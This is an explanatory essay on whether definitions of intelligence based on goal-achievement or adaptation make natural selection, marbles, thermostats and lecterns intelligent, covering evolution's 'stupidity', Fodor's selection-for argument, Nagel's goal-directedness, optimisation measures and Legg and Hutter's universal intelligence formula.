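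The experiment lasted three years. In two of the four populations, the bacteria lost genes that repair DNA, and their overall mutation rate rose at least 300-fold. In a third, one gene acquired extra copies of a seven-letter DNA sequence. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so one extra copy garbles everything after it and switches the gene off. Losing the copy switches the gene on again. Such repeats are prone to copying errors, and that gene's mutation rate rose about 10,000-fold. Once lineages were switching in this way, the share that died out at each transition fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

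Barnett and his colleagues write that the gene "appears to anticipate" environmental change. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics* says that the results challenge the view that evolution operates without foresight. In Scimex's *How evolution can improve the ability to evolve* (2025), the researchers refer more cautiously to mechanisms that only "seem to confer" foresight. That wording fits the experiment better. The repeat keeps switching common whether or not a switch would help, and it spread because lineages with it had survived earlier changes of the same kind.

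Without selection among lineages, in which the researchers replaced failed lineages with successful ones, all four populations would have died out early. Many biologists think that such conditions are rare in nature, although some disease-causing bacteria have similar repeats in genes that help them evade the immune system. A changing environment also doesn't reliably make populations better at adapting. According to Space Daily, a team that compared many populations in many environments found that change sometimes helped them reach higher fitness and sometimes prevented it.

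### Blind variation and lost mutations

Biologists call mutations random in the sense that an organism's need for a mutation does not make it more likely. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested this by growing many separate cultures of bacteria and exposing each to a virus. If the virus had prompted the bacteria to become resistant, every culture should have contained roughly the same number of resistant cells. Instead, most had few or none and a handful had many. In that handful, a resistant mutant had evidently appeared by chance and multiplied before exposure to the virus.

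Selection also doesn't favour a change for its future usefulness. In a giraffe, a nerve from the brain to the voice box runs down into the chest, loops round an artery and comes back up the neck, a detour of several metres. The route was short in fishlike ancestors that had no neck. The nerve lengthened as necks did, whereas an engineer would have rerouted it.

Even a helpful mutation usually disappears. If its carriers leave on average 1 + *s* times as many offspring as everybody else, and *s* is small, the chance that it spreads to the whole population is about

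2*s*

so a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage succeeds only about 2 per cent of the time. It starts in a single individual, and bad luck can easily remove it. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* puts the chance of loss in the very first generation at about 37 per cent when the advantage is small. The danger continues until there are enough carriers for their luck to average out. The formula, which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1927, has held up well. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports simulations in a population of 250,000 that follow it closely for small advantages.

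The lucky mutations then spread slowly. By the replicator equation, a 1 per cent advantage multiplies the ratio of mutant to ordinary copies of the gene by 1.01 in each generation. A million people carry two million copies, because each person has two. To go from one mutant copy to all but one, the ratio must rise from about one in two million to about two million to one, which takes roughly

2 × ln(2,000,000) / 0.01 ≈ 2,900 generations

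At 25 years per generation, that is more than 70,000 years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, uses such figures in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) to argue that evolution is stupid. He counts one copy of the gene per person and gets 2,763 generations for the same case. He adds that evolution does worse when one gene is useful only in combination with another. Suppose gene B gives a 5 per cent advantage to organisms that have gene A and no advantage to the rest. While only 1 per cent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent, and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand. So A usually has to become common before B can spread. A programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because she can make one part in anticipation of another. She can also learn from a single test case, which selection cannot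 do in Valiant's model.

Yudkowsky describes natural selection as an optimisation process, meaning one that reliably moves things towards outcomes ranked high on some scale. He later proposed measuring the power of such processes in bits. An optimisation process need not have a mind. *Stupidity of Evolution*, a wiki entry by Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor, calls evolution "an accidentally occurring optimizer without a brain" and says it is remarkable that it works at all.

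The figures slightly understate what selection can do, because they cover one mutation at a time. A large population tests many at once, and bacteria that divide every hour get through 2,900 generations in about four months. Wasted attempts don't rule out intelligence either, since chemists looking for a new drug also discard most of the compounds they try. But chemists change their search when they understand why a compound failed, while selection only changes which organisms are available for the next round. Selection is closer to the sheer trial and error that Legg and Hutter thought might take little intelligence.

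### Reasons that nobody has

Dennett thought it makes sense to speak of reasons in nature even where nobody has them. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of its foster parents' nest. The reason is that the parents will then bring all their food to the cuckoo, but the chick doesn't know this, and neither did anybody else when the habit evolved. Dennett called such reasons free-floating rationales. Biologists rely on them whenever they ask what a strange organ is for, and the question often leads to discoveries.

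Daniel Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards natural selection and to write of what "Mother Nature" had in mind, while insisting that selection has no mind. A cuckoo chick's reason for clearing the nest is shorthand for a history in which chicks that did so left more descendants. That history explains why the habit exists without requiring any process to have considered the alternatives.

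The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot select for one trait rather than another that always accompanies it. He made the argument in a 2007 article and in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), written with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. In the Arctic, for example, polar bears that are white also match their surroundings, so bears with one trait leave exactly as many cubs as bears with the other. A breeder could select for whiteness and not for camouflage because she can intend one without the other, but natural selection has no intentions. A law of nature about which trait raises fitness might settle the matter, but Fodor denied that such laws exist, because whether a trait helps depends on countless details of the circumstances. He concluded that there is no fact about which trait selection favoured, and that explanations by natural selection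 therefore fail.

Critics, including the philosophers Elliott Sober, Ned Block and Philip Kitcher, answered that causes can distinguish the trait selected for from traits that merely accompany it, which Fodor thought only minds or laws could do. Sober had earlier described a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through a series of sieves. The smallest balls happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom. The toy selects for smallness, not greenness, because a ball's size is what lets it through. A large ball painted green would still get stuck. Similarly, a white bear would be conspicuous on dark rock, so the bear benefits from matching its surroundings, not from whiteness as such.

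Some pairs of traits may be impossible to separate in this way. If every small dark thing that flew past a frog's ancestors was a fly, it may be pointless to ask whether selection favoured catching flies or catching small dark things. Dennett accepted that such questions sometimes have no answer, for both selection and belief. But selection plainly favoured the heart's pumping, not the thumping sound that comes with it, so Fodor's argument does not defeat explanations by natural selection. These explanations hold because selection works like a sieve, however, which gives no support to the idea that selection has aims.

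### Does selection maximise anything?

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at Bristol, distinguishes two ways biologists attribute agency in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). They often treat an organism as an agent that pursues survival or reproduction, as when they ask what a bird gains by singing. They also sometimes treat natural selection as an agent that chooses the best available design. An organism can behave as though it had goals even if the process that produced it has none, but people easily move from one view to the other.

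Okasha finds a stronger case for treating organisms as agents than for treating natural selection as one. An organism's traits mostly serve a common purpose, since its eyes, legs and liver all help it survive and reproduce. Some genes are exceptions, because they spread by getting into more than their fair share of sperm or eggs, at the organism's expense. Selection as a whole has much less unity of purpose. Yudkowsky points out that the evolution of foxes works against that of rabbits. A single agent directing both would be helping foxes catch rabbits while also helping rabbits escape.

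In the simplest case, selection within a single population makes its members fitter on average. In the table of types A, B and C, mean fitness rises from 1.7 in the first generation to 2.06 in the next, and keeps rising towards 3. In 1930 the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher proved a theorem that many people took to mean that mean fitness always rises. Most specialists now think it describes only part of the change in fitness, leaving out the effect of changes in the environment, which includes an organism's competitors.

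Suppose each tree in a forest competes for light with one neighbour. Two short trees leave three seedlings each. Two tall trees leave only two each, because trunks are expensive to grow and neither gains any light. When a tall tree stands next to a short one, the tall tree leaves four seedlings and the short one leaves one. If 90 per cent of the trees are short and neighbours are random, then

short trees leave 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 seedlings

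tall trees leave 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 seedlings

and the average is 2.9. Tall trees leave more seedlings whatever the mix, so they spread until every tree is tall, and by then the average has fallen to 2. Selection alone has made the whole forest worse at reproducing.

Average fitness can fall because a tree's fitness depends on how common the other type is. This dependence is also the feature of the replicator equation that has no counterpart in Bayes' rule. Anyone who calls selection intelligent because it achieves goals therefore has to say which goal it achieves in the forest. The goal can't be to raise average fitness, because average fitness falls. It could be for whichever type leaves more offspring to become more common, but that follows from the arithmetic, and selection could not fail at it.

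## Do these definitions make everything intelligent?

Natural selection is not alone in having a goal that it cannot fail at. It is just as easy to find one for a stone or a dripping tap. The triviality objection starts from this point. It is the charge that a definition admits so many systems that the word "intelligent" tells us almost nothing about any of them. Against goal-achievement definitions, the argument runs like this:

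1. Whatever a system does, its behaviour fits some goal.
2. A system whose behaviour fits a goal achieves that goal.
3. Whatever achieves a goal is intelligent.
4. So everything is intelligent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender has to reject at least one of them.

### A lectern and a reward of zero

Dennett raised a version of this objection against his own theory of belief. He asked his audience to treat the lectern as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. An agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett admitted that if this makes the lectern an intentional system, then "anything at all is".

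Computer scientists meet the same difficulty when they try to infer a goal from behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives each situation a number, and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always among them. Every policy then collects nothing, whether it makes a robot vacuum the carpet or drive in circles, so all policies are optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out.

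Nothing could count as failing at such a goal, so a defender can fairly say that it isn't a goal. The critic can then propose a goal that allows failure, by giving one point for the exact series of things the system did and none for anything else. A leaf that drifts onto a particular paving stone by a particular path scores one point, and would have scored zero by any other path.

Watching the leaf more closely would not rule this goal out. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward behind it. For one class of problems, they narrow down the reward by observing behaviour in sufficiently different environments. Philosophers had already tried something similar to separate real goals from invented ones.

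### The same objection to adaptation

A parallel argument applies to definitions based on adaptation. Anything that lasts in an environment is adjusted to it, at least well enough to last. If being adjusted to an environment is enough to make something intelligent, then a boulder that has lasted for years is intelligent.

The boulder arguably doesn't adjust, because adjusting is something a system does and the boulder has done nothing. But some lifeless things do change to suit their surroundings. Sand takes the shape of its bucket, as Thórisson observed, and waves wear a pebble smooth.

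Another answer is that adapting has to be good for whatever adapts. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* compares a plant with the vortex in a draining bath. Both need a steady supply of water to continue. He argues that water is good for the plant because it promotes the plant's own interests, which don't depend on what anyone else wants from the plant. The vortex, in his view, has no such interests, so water keeps it going without being good for it.

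This excludes boulders, sand and vortices but keeps plants and bacteria. It also makes the definition depend on a theory of which things have interests. Bedau thinks most people agree on which things do, but he concedes that explaining it would take a theory of value, which he does not supply.

### Marbles, pendulums and Nagel's repair

In the mid-twentieth century, Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel tried to define a goal without mentioning purposes, interests or minds. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls their approach the system-property theory. On this theory, a system has a goal if its behaviour shows both plasticity and persistence, so that it reaches the same outcome from different starting points and despite disturbances.

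One of Nagel's examples was mammal blood, which stays about 90 per cent water. If the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it. An observer can check this without considering what anybody wants.

The lectern fails the test because it doesn't go back if somebody pushes it across the room. The leaf fails too, because a different breeze would have taken it to a different paving stone. Premise 2 of the triviality argument is therefore false if "achieves" implies more than a match on one occasion. It should imply more, because McCarthy defines intelligence as an ability, as do Legg and Hutter, and an ability depends on what a system would do in other circumstances as well as what it did.

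But the critic can instead give the lectern the goal of being at rest. Friction brings it to a stop whichever way someone shoves it and, within limits, however hard. The standard example is a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after a nudge. A pendulum hanging in still air does the same. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem, because many systems settle into a steady state and nearly all of them are plastic and persistent in doing so. Nagel wrote that if all such systems counted, the concept of being goal-directed "would not be differentiating".

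Nagel repaired the definition by requiring the variables to be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible, within limits, with any value of the other at that moment. In a simple pendulum, the position of the bob fixes the force that pulls it back, so the two are not independent. It is less clear which variables have to be independent in a system with a real goal. Bedau works through six versions of the requirement and finds a counterexample to each.

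| Requirement | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum passes if it hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | A pendulum with a steel bob passes if there is a magnet below it, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the water in the blood |
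| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces | Most systems with real goals fail, because a working system matches its response to the disturbance |
| The disturbing and restoring forces are independent apart from any match that the system itself produces | A marble in a bowl passes, because the match disappears if somebody shatters the bowl |
| The link between disturbance and response is not simple and direct | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum passes |

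Bedau uses the shattered bowl to answer Nagel's example of the Watt governor. The governor's arms spread as a steam engine speeds up, which reduces the steam. If somebody disconnects the governor, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed, so the link between the two depends on how the parts are arranged and not on a law of nature alone. Bedau says the same is true of the marble, since gravity brings it back only because of the bowl's shape.

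His elaborate pendulum hangs from a balloon by a rubber band and swings over an electromagnet. A generator at a distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the temperature of the rubber depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. It is complicated, but it has no more of a goal than a plain pendulum.

Nothing in this device measures where the bob is. If a sensor did, and increased the current whenever the bob strayed, the pendulum would be using feedback control, and saying it had a goal would be no stranger than saying a thermostat has one. Requiring feedback therefore works better than requiring complexity. But it still includes thermostats, and a stubborn critic will say that the slope under the marble already "measures" how far the marble has strayed.

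Bedau concludes that the marble lacks a goal at least partly because its return to the bottom of the bowl has no value to anyone. He imagines an animal that keeps its balance with a marble-like organ in a bowl-like socket. The physics is the same, but the marble is now part of a system with a goal. Value can't fully explain goals, though, since a smoker who searches the house for a cigarette is pursuing something bad for her. Requiring value also doesn't rule out the thermostat, because it benefits the householder.

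The theory that defines goals by plasticity and persistence also has trouble with goals that are never reached. Tugby discusses a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which no mouse ever comes. The cat's goal is still a mouse, so the theory has to appeal to what the cat would do if one appeared. But the cat might abandon the mouse if its owner brought salmon at that moment, even though it had been after the mouse until then. One could add that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it, but the same is true of any system and any outcome, such as a lectern reaching the moon, so this addition would make the theory trivial again.

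### Does the goal help anyone to predict?

Dennett excluded the lectern because attributing a desire to it doesn't help us predict anything new. More generally, a goal should count only if it predicts a system's behaviour better than other descriptions do, or equally well in fewer words.

Suppose a rat in a maze turns left or right at 100 junctions. Recording its turns takes 100 binary digits. The goal of making exactly those turns takes at least as many, because it contains the whole record, and it predicts nothing about the rat's next trip. Now suppose there is cheese at one of 1,024 places in the maze. Ten digits are enough to identify the place, and anybody with a map can then work out most of the turns, including those the rat would make from a new starting point. The reward of zero is very short, but it also predicts nothing, because all behaviour fits it equally well.

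The marble is harder to exclude. Calculating its exact path in an uneven bowl may take a lot of work, whereas "it wants to be at the lowest point" predicts in a few words roughly where it will stop. Dennett describes an electrician who used this kind of reasoning to protect his water pump from lightning. The electrician explained that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking the second best, so he gave it a path more obvious than the pump.

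A description that assumes a goal should be compared with the best short description of any kind, not only with physics in full detail. "Marbles stop at low points" is as short as saying that the marble wants to reach a low point, and it predicts the same thing. Two rules about 19 °C and 21 °C do the same for the thermostat. But no goal-free description of similar length predicts a good chess program's moves as well as the assumption that it is trying to win.

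On this test, the first premise is false, since most behaviour fits a goal only in the sense that somebody could invent one for it. A drawback is that the verdict depends on which rival descriptions are available. Before anybody thought of the tube model, someone watching a slime mold in a maze might reasonably have said that it wanted a short route. After the discovery of a simple rule about flow, the slime mold would no longer count as having that goal, even though its behaviour had not changed. A defender can answer that the goal was never there and people were mistaken. That position is coherent, but it means that nobody can be sure a system has a goal until they are sure that no simpler rule will turn up.

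### Optimisation in bits

A defender might instead accept that marbles achieve goals and argue that they are hardly intelligent at all. That requires a scale. Yudkowsky proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power*, based on how unlikely it is that a random choice would do as well. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* states it simply. Rank all the possible outcomes, count those at least as good as the one that occurred, and divide by the total:

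optimisation in bits = −log₂(outcomes at least as good / all outcomes)

Getting the second best of eight outcomes gives −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good.

Suppose that a room could be at any temperature within a range of 40 degrees, all equally likely, and that a thermostat keeps it within a band of 2 degrees. The thermostat scores

−log₂(2/40) ≈ 4.3 bits

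Suppose also that a ball rolls into a hollow and stops within one particular square centimetre out of 10,000. It scores

−log₂(1/10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits

The ball scores 9 bits higher than the thermostat. Even a much better thermostat that kept the room within a fifth of a degree would score only 7.6 bits. If the lectern stays exactly where it is in a room with a million square centimetres of floor, it scores 19.9 bits, more than either the ball or the thermostat.

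These scores depend on what counts as a random try, a question raised in *How to measure optimisation power*. They treat every temperature and every patch of floor as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows a different baseline, such as what would happen if nobody acted. Under that baseline, a lectern stays where it is and a ball in a hollow rolls to the bottom, so both score zero. The thermostat still scores 4.3 bits if the temperature would otherwise have varied across all 40 degrees.

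That ranking is much more sensible, but getting it requires somebody to decide that the thermostat acts on the room while the ball only rolls, which is the distinction the scale was supposed to provide. The scale also leaves out how a result came about, so a lottery ticket that wins at odds of one in a million scores as high as the lectern.

In the discussion under *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky said he was not equating intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain, and promised a further post on efficiency across domains.

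### Search efficiency

Efficiency is the subject of a more recent proposal. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, compare what it costs a system to reach a goal with what it would cost a blind search. They describe a problem by the states a system can be in, the moves between them, the moves that are physically impossible, a scale of better and worse states, and how far ahead the system can look. Search efficiency is then

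*K* = log₁₀(*τ*_blind / *τ*_agent)

where *τ*_blind is the average cost of reaching the goal by a random walk and *τ*_agent is the average cost for the system itself. The cost can be in steps, time or energy. A *K* of zero means that the system does no better than chance, and each further unit means that it is ten times more efficient.

Chis-Ciure and Levin apply this to an amoeba that follows a chemical signal and to planarian flatworms that regrow their heads after exposure to barium. On assumptions they call conservative, the amoeba is about 200 times as efficient as blind search, which makes *K* about 2.3. The flatworm is about a sextillion (10^21) times as efficient, which makes *K* about 21. They expect the objection that organisms obviously do better than chance, and answer that *K* turns this truism into something researchers can measure, compare and refute.

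Lifeless things also do better than chance, though. Suppose a marble rolls down a trough 200 steps long. A random walk that starts at the top, moves up or down with equal probability, and turns back whenever it returns to the top takes 200² = 40,000 steps on average to reach the bottom. The marble takes 200, so it is 200 times as efficient as the random walk, the same ratio as for the amoeba.

A set of 70 compass needles, each able to point only north or south, would also come close to the flatworm. Someone turning one needle at random each time would need roughly 2⁷⁰ turns, a little over a sextillion, to get them all pointing north at once. Left to themselves, the needles need at most 70 turns, so *K* is about 19. *K* is this large because the problem has many parts that the needles solve separately. Chis-Ciure and Levin themselves show that *K* adds up across independent stages.

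One possible objection is that a marble can't roll uphill by itself. The random walk must respect the same physical constraints as the system, so if uphill moves are impossible, blind search can only go down, and *K* falls to zero. But one could also count the amoeba's internal chemistry among the constraints, and its *K* would shrink too. People treat the amoeba's tendency to follow the signal as a policy, and the marble's tendency to roll down as a constraint, because they already think of the amoeba as an agent.

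Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that *K* is "only as good as the null model". They also base the scale of better and worse states on the system's own objectives, such as survival. A marble has no objectives, so this requirement excludes it whatever its score. *K* may still be useful for comparing two amoebas, or an amoeba with a mutant, since the same choices apply to both.

### Flint's optimising systems

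In *The ground of optimization*, Flint considers whole systems, such as the builders together with the house or the ball together with the valley, rather than dividing the world into an agent and its surroundings. A whole is an optimising system if it tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations into a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so despite disturbances.

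One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if their data were changed this way. A tree is another example, because it grows back after losing a branch and may sprout again from the base of the trunk.

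Many things do not qualify. If somebody moves one of several billiard balls in mid-roll, the balls all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite that receives a push stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but a drop that is already outside does not tend to go back in. A rock on a beach remains a rock. Even the universe as a whole hardly qualifies. It tends towards disorder, but almost all its possible configurations are disordered, so the target is scarcely smaller than the starting set.

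Not everything is an optimising system, then, but a ball in a valley is. Flint accepts this and calls it a weak one. The ball recovers from a push but not from a barrier across its path, and it would stop rolling if somebody made it into a cube. If a robot in the valley has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint therefore grades systems by robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance they can absorb and how large. The ordering is plausible for the ball and the robot. It is less clear how to compare a marble with a heated house, because there is no rule for counting kinds of disturbance. (Is a push from the left a different kind from a push from the right?)

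Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give the system a new target. Altering a few of the robot's memory cells can make it take the ball somewhere else, but no small change will make a ball without a robot go to a different place. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genes in all its cells. A small turn of a thermostat's dial changes the temperature the house returns to, so this test ranks thermostats above marbles but, unfortunately, also above trees.

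### The version that survives

The argument that everything is intelligent fails. It relies on goals that somebody invents to match a single stretch of behaviour, and an ability to achieve a goal requires more than that. Billiard balls, satellites and falling leaves have no such ability with respect to where they end up. A more modest argument is harder to answer:

1. A system achieves a goal if it reaches the same outcome from many starting points and in spite of disturbances.
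2. Marbles in bowls, pendulums and a great many other lifeless things do this.
3. Whatever achieves goals is intelligent to some degree.
4. So a great many lifeless things are intelligent to some degree.

A defender can reject the first premise and also require that a description of the system in terms of a goal predict its behavior better than any equally short description without one. This requirement excludes marbles, pendulums and simple thermostats, but it is a substantial addition that McCarthy's definition does not contain. Anyone who adopts it must also apply it to slime molds and markets, and it may exclude some of them.

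Another response is to accept that these definitions make everything intelligent but deny that this matters. Everything on Earth has a temperature, and the word is still useful because we can measure which things are hotter. A property that everything has is trivial only if nobody can say how much of it each thing has. So far, the scales for intelligence do this badly. Depending on the baseline, a lectern scores either zero or more than a thermostat when intelligence is measured in bits, and a marble can score the same as an amoeba when it is measured by search efficiency. Legg and Hutter's formula, which adds up success over many environments, is an attempt at a better scale.

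Among adaptation definitions, the modest argument is a problem only for those that require only adjustment. Colvin's and Wang's definitions both exclude the marble because it does not change with experience.

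## Would requiring range, novelty or learning exclude the unwanted cases?

An ordinary thermostat does one thing, always in the same way. Philosophers have long treated narrowness and sameness as signs that a machine or an animal doesn't think. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes argued that a machine might do many things as well as or better than a person but would fail at others. He called reason a "universal instrument" that works in every kind of situation, whereas a machine would need a special arrangement of parts for each kind of action. He thought it practically impossible to fit enough arrangements into one machine for all the situations of life. He added that animals may be more skilful than people at one task and hopeless at most others, much as a clock keeps time better than people can.

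In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle points out that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks perfectly, yet we call neither intelligent. In Ryle's view, an intelligent person applies standards to her own performance by watching for mistakes, correcting them and building on what went well. The seal fails this condition even though it learned its tricks, because each performance now copies the one before. A thermostat also fails it, because it corrects the room's temperature without ever improving how it does so.

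Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* the best-known animal example of behaviour that looks thoughtful but is completely rigid. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects again. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported doing this to one wasp forty times in a row.

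Fred Keijzer, a philosopher who traced the story's history in 2013, found that the evidence had always been mixed. Fabre met wasps in another colony that pulled the cricket straight in after he had moved it two or three times, and later experimenters got varied results too. The story illustrates inflexibility well, but it is poor evidence about *Sphex*. Even if the results had been consistent, one odd test would reveal little about an animal's range.

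### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter wanted a test of range that covers every situation a computer could simulate. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. Each μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and also rewards, numbers that indicate how well it is doing. An environment therefore includes a goal. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is never more than 1. The sign Σ means that one adds up the results for all the environments.

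The remaining term weights each environment by its complexity, *K*(μ), which is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra digit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten digits counts for about a thousandth. Legg and Hutter give simple environments the most weight because they want to reward the use of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should guess that 10 comes next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

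Good judgement can still lead to a bad result. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?", and the player gets each note if she says yes. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes. But the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13, so a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter argue from this that intelligence means choosing what is most likely to work. Because their formula covers so many environments, this kind of luck has little effect on the total score.

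"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" compares three agents. One acts at random. Another is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The third keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. It takes the most promising action nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise. The random agent scores low because it misses even the simplest patterns. Deep Blue earns a lot of reward at chess, but chess counts for little in the total score because it takes a long program to describe, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. The simple learner beats both because almost every environment contains some pattern it can use. Agents that remember one step further back, or look one step further ahead, score higher still.

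This ranking matches Descartes's view of clocks. Oddly, it could also score a thermostat higher than Deep Blue, because a heated room takes a much shorter program to describe than chess does.

### Two rooms

Suppose there are only two environments. One is a normal heated room. In the other, the heater is wired in reverse, so it runs when the controller switches it off and stops when the controller switches it on. A thermostat scores 1 in the normal room and 0 in the other. A learner first tries both switch positions, which loses it a little reward, and then keeps to whatever works. It scores 0.9 in each room.

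| Weight of normal room | Weight of reversed room | Thermostat | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| 1/2 | 1/64 | 0.5 | 0.46 |

With equal weights, the learner scores much higher than the thermostat. With the weights in the second row, the thermostat ranks as more intelligent, although neither system has changed. The learner leads only while the normal room has less than nine times the weight of the reversed one. Each extra digit in a room's program halves that room's weight, so the learner stays ahead if the normal room's program is three digits shorter, which gives it eight times the weight, but falls behind if it is four digits shorter, which gives it sixteen times.

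### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on its language, or more exactly on the imaginary computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Legg and Veness point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that if the reference machine resembled Lisp, a programming language built around lists, environments made of lists would have short programs and large weights. If it resembled Prolog, a language built around logical rules, environments with logical rules would get more weight.

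For many purposes, the choice of machine hardly matters. A translator of fixed length can convert programs from one machine to another, so switching machines adds at most that length to a program. A hundred extra binary digits are negligible in a program of a billion digits, but they can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ in Legg and Hutter's formula, which converts program lengths into weights.

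One construction in Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment in which the first action determines all later reward. Suppose an agent that starts by switching a heater on receives the full reward forever, and one that starts by leaving it off receives nothing. Every agent of the first kind then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. A thermostat in a cold room would rank among the most intelligent things possible, and so would a switch jammed in the "on" position.

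Leike and Hutter also proved that, for any rule of behaviour a computer could follow, even doing nothing, one can choose a reference machine that brings the rule's score as close to the maximum as one likes. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine but can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

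In 2007, Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine can change the ranking. They expected the effect to be small for very capable agents, and they thought natural choices of machine would leave the order of their simple agents much the same. The machines in the 2015 proofs are deliberately perverse, and Leike and Hutter say they should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to identify a natural one. One attempt ranked machines by how easily they simulate each other, but the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but choosing that standard raises the same problem. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), more exploration would help AIXI overcome a bad starting point. This would not change the scale used to rank agents.

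Legg and Veness's practical test has a better way of dealing with thermostats. It generates random programs and uses each one as an environment. It runs each environment twice, once with its normal rewards and once with gains and losses swapped. An agent that acts at random scores zero on average. Any agent that ignores rewards must also score zero on average, because it behaves the same way in both runs and the results cancel out. A thermostat responds only to temperature, so if it earns 1 where warmth is good, it earns −1 where warmth is bad, and its total is zero whatever the weights.

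This method excludes thermostats without an arbitrary threshold, but it would also give no credit for a spider's inherited skill at building webs, however good the webs were. It also gives every goal the same weight as its opposite, so a world where food harms an animal counts as much as one where food nourishes it.

### How wide is a wide range?

Outside the formula, somebody has to decide what counts as a different environment. A thermostat works in kitchens, churches and greenhouses, which could count as three environments or one. If they count as one, requiring range excludes the thermostat. Under the same requirement, a slime mold gets some credit for handling mazes, bright light and bitter chemicals, and an ant colony gets more for choosing nests and moving awkward loads.

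Range does much less to exclude markets and natural selection. The same auction rules can allocate tin, wheat or radio frequencies, although a critic could call these a single task with different labels. Selection has produced organisms that live in deserts, in hot springs and inside other animals. Ranking by range would put selection above a crow, which few people would accept. Setting a minimum number of environments wouldn't help, because any minimum low enough to include the crow would also include selection.

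### Novel goals

Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai make novelty a condition of intelligence in *Defining intelligence* (2024). They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve novel goals through perceptual and cognitive processes, and artificial intelligence as a machine's maximal capacity to do so through computational processes. They distinguish this capacity from achievement and expertise, which people acquire through study and practice. A student who repeats memorised answers on a test shows achievement, but she would need to answer questions that are new to her to show intelligence.

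If intelligence requires pursuing new goals, it is hard to say how new they must be. When a householder who has always chosen 20 °C sets the dial to 23 °C, the thermostat reaches a temperature it has never aimed at before. Nobody would call that intelligent, so the goal must differ in kind and not only in amount. But then slime molds and ant colonies fail too. The slime mold in the Towers of Hanoi maze and the ants with the T-shaped load faced new problems, but they were after food, as their ancestors had been. Most animals, including clever ones, would fail for the same reason. If a new problem is enough, the slime mold, the ant colony and natural selection all pass, since bacteria have evolved resistance to drugs that none of their ancestors met. Markets pass under either requirement because people use them for recent aims, such as trading permits to emit carbon dioxide, though those aims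 belong to the people.

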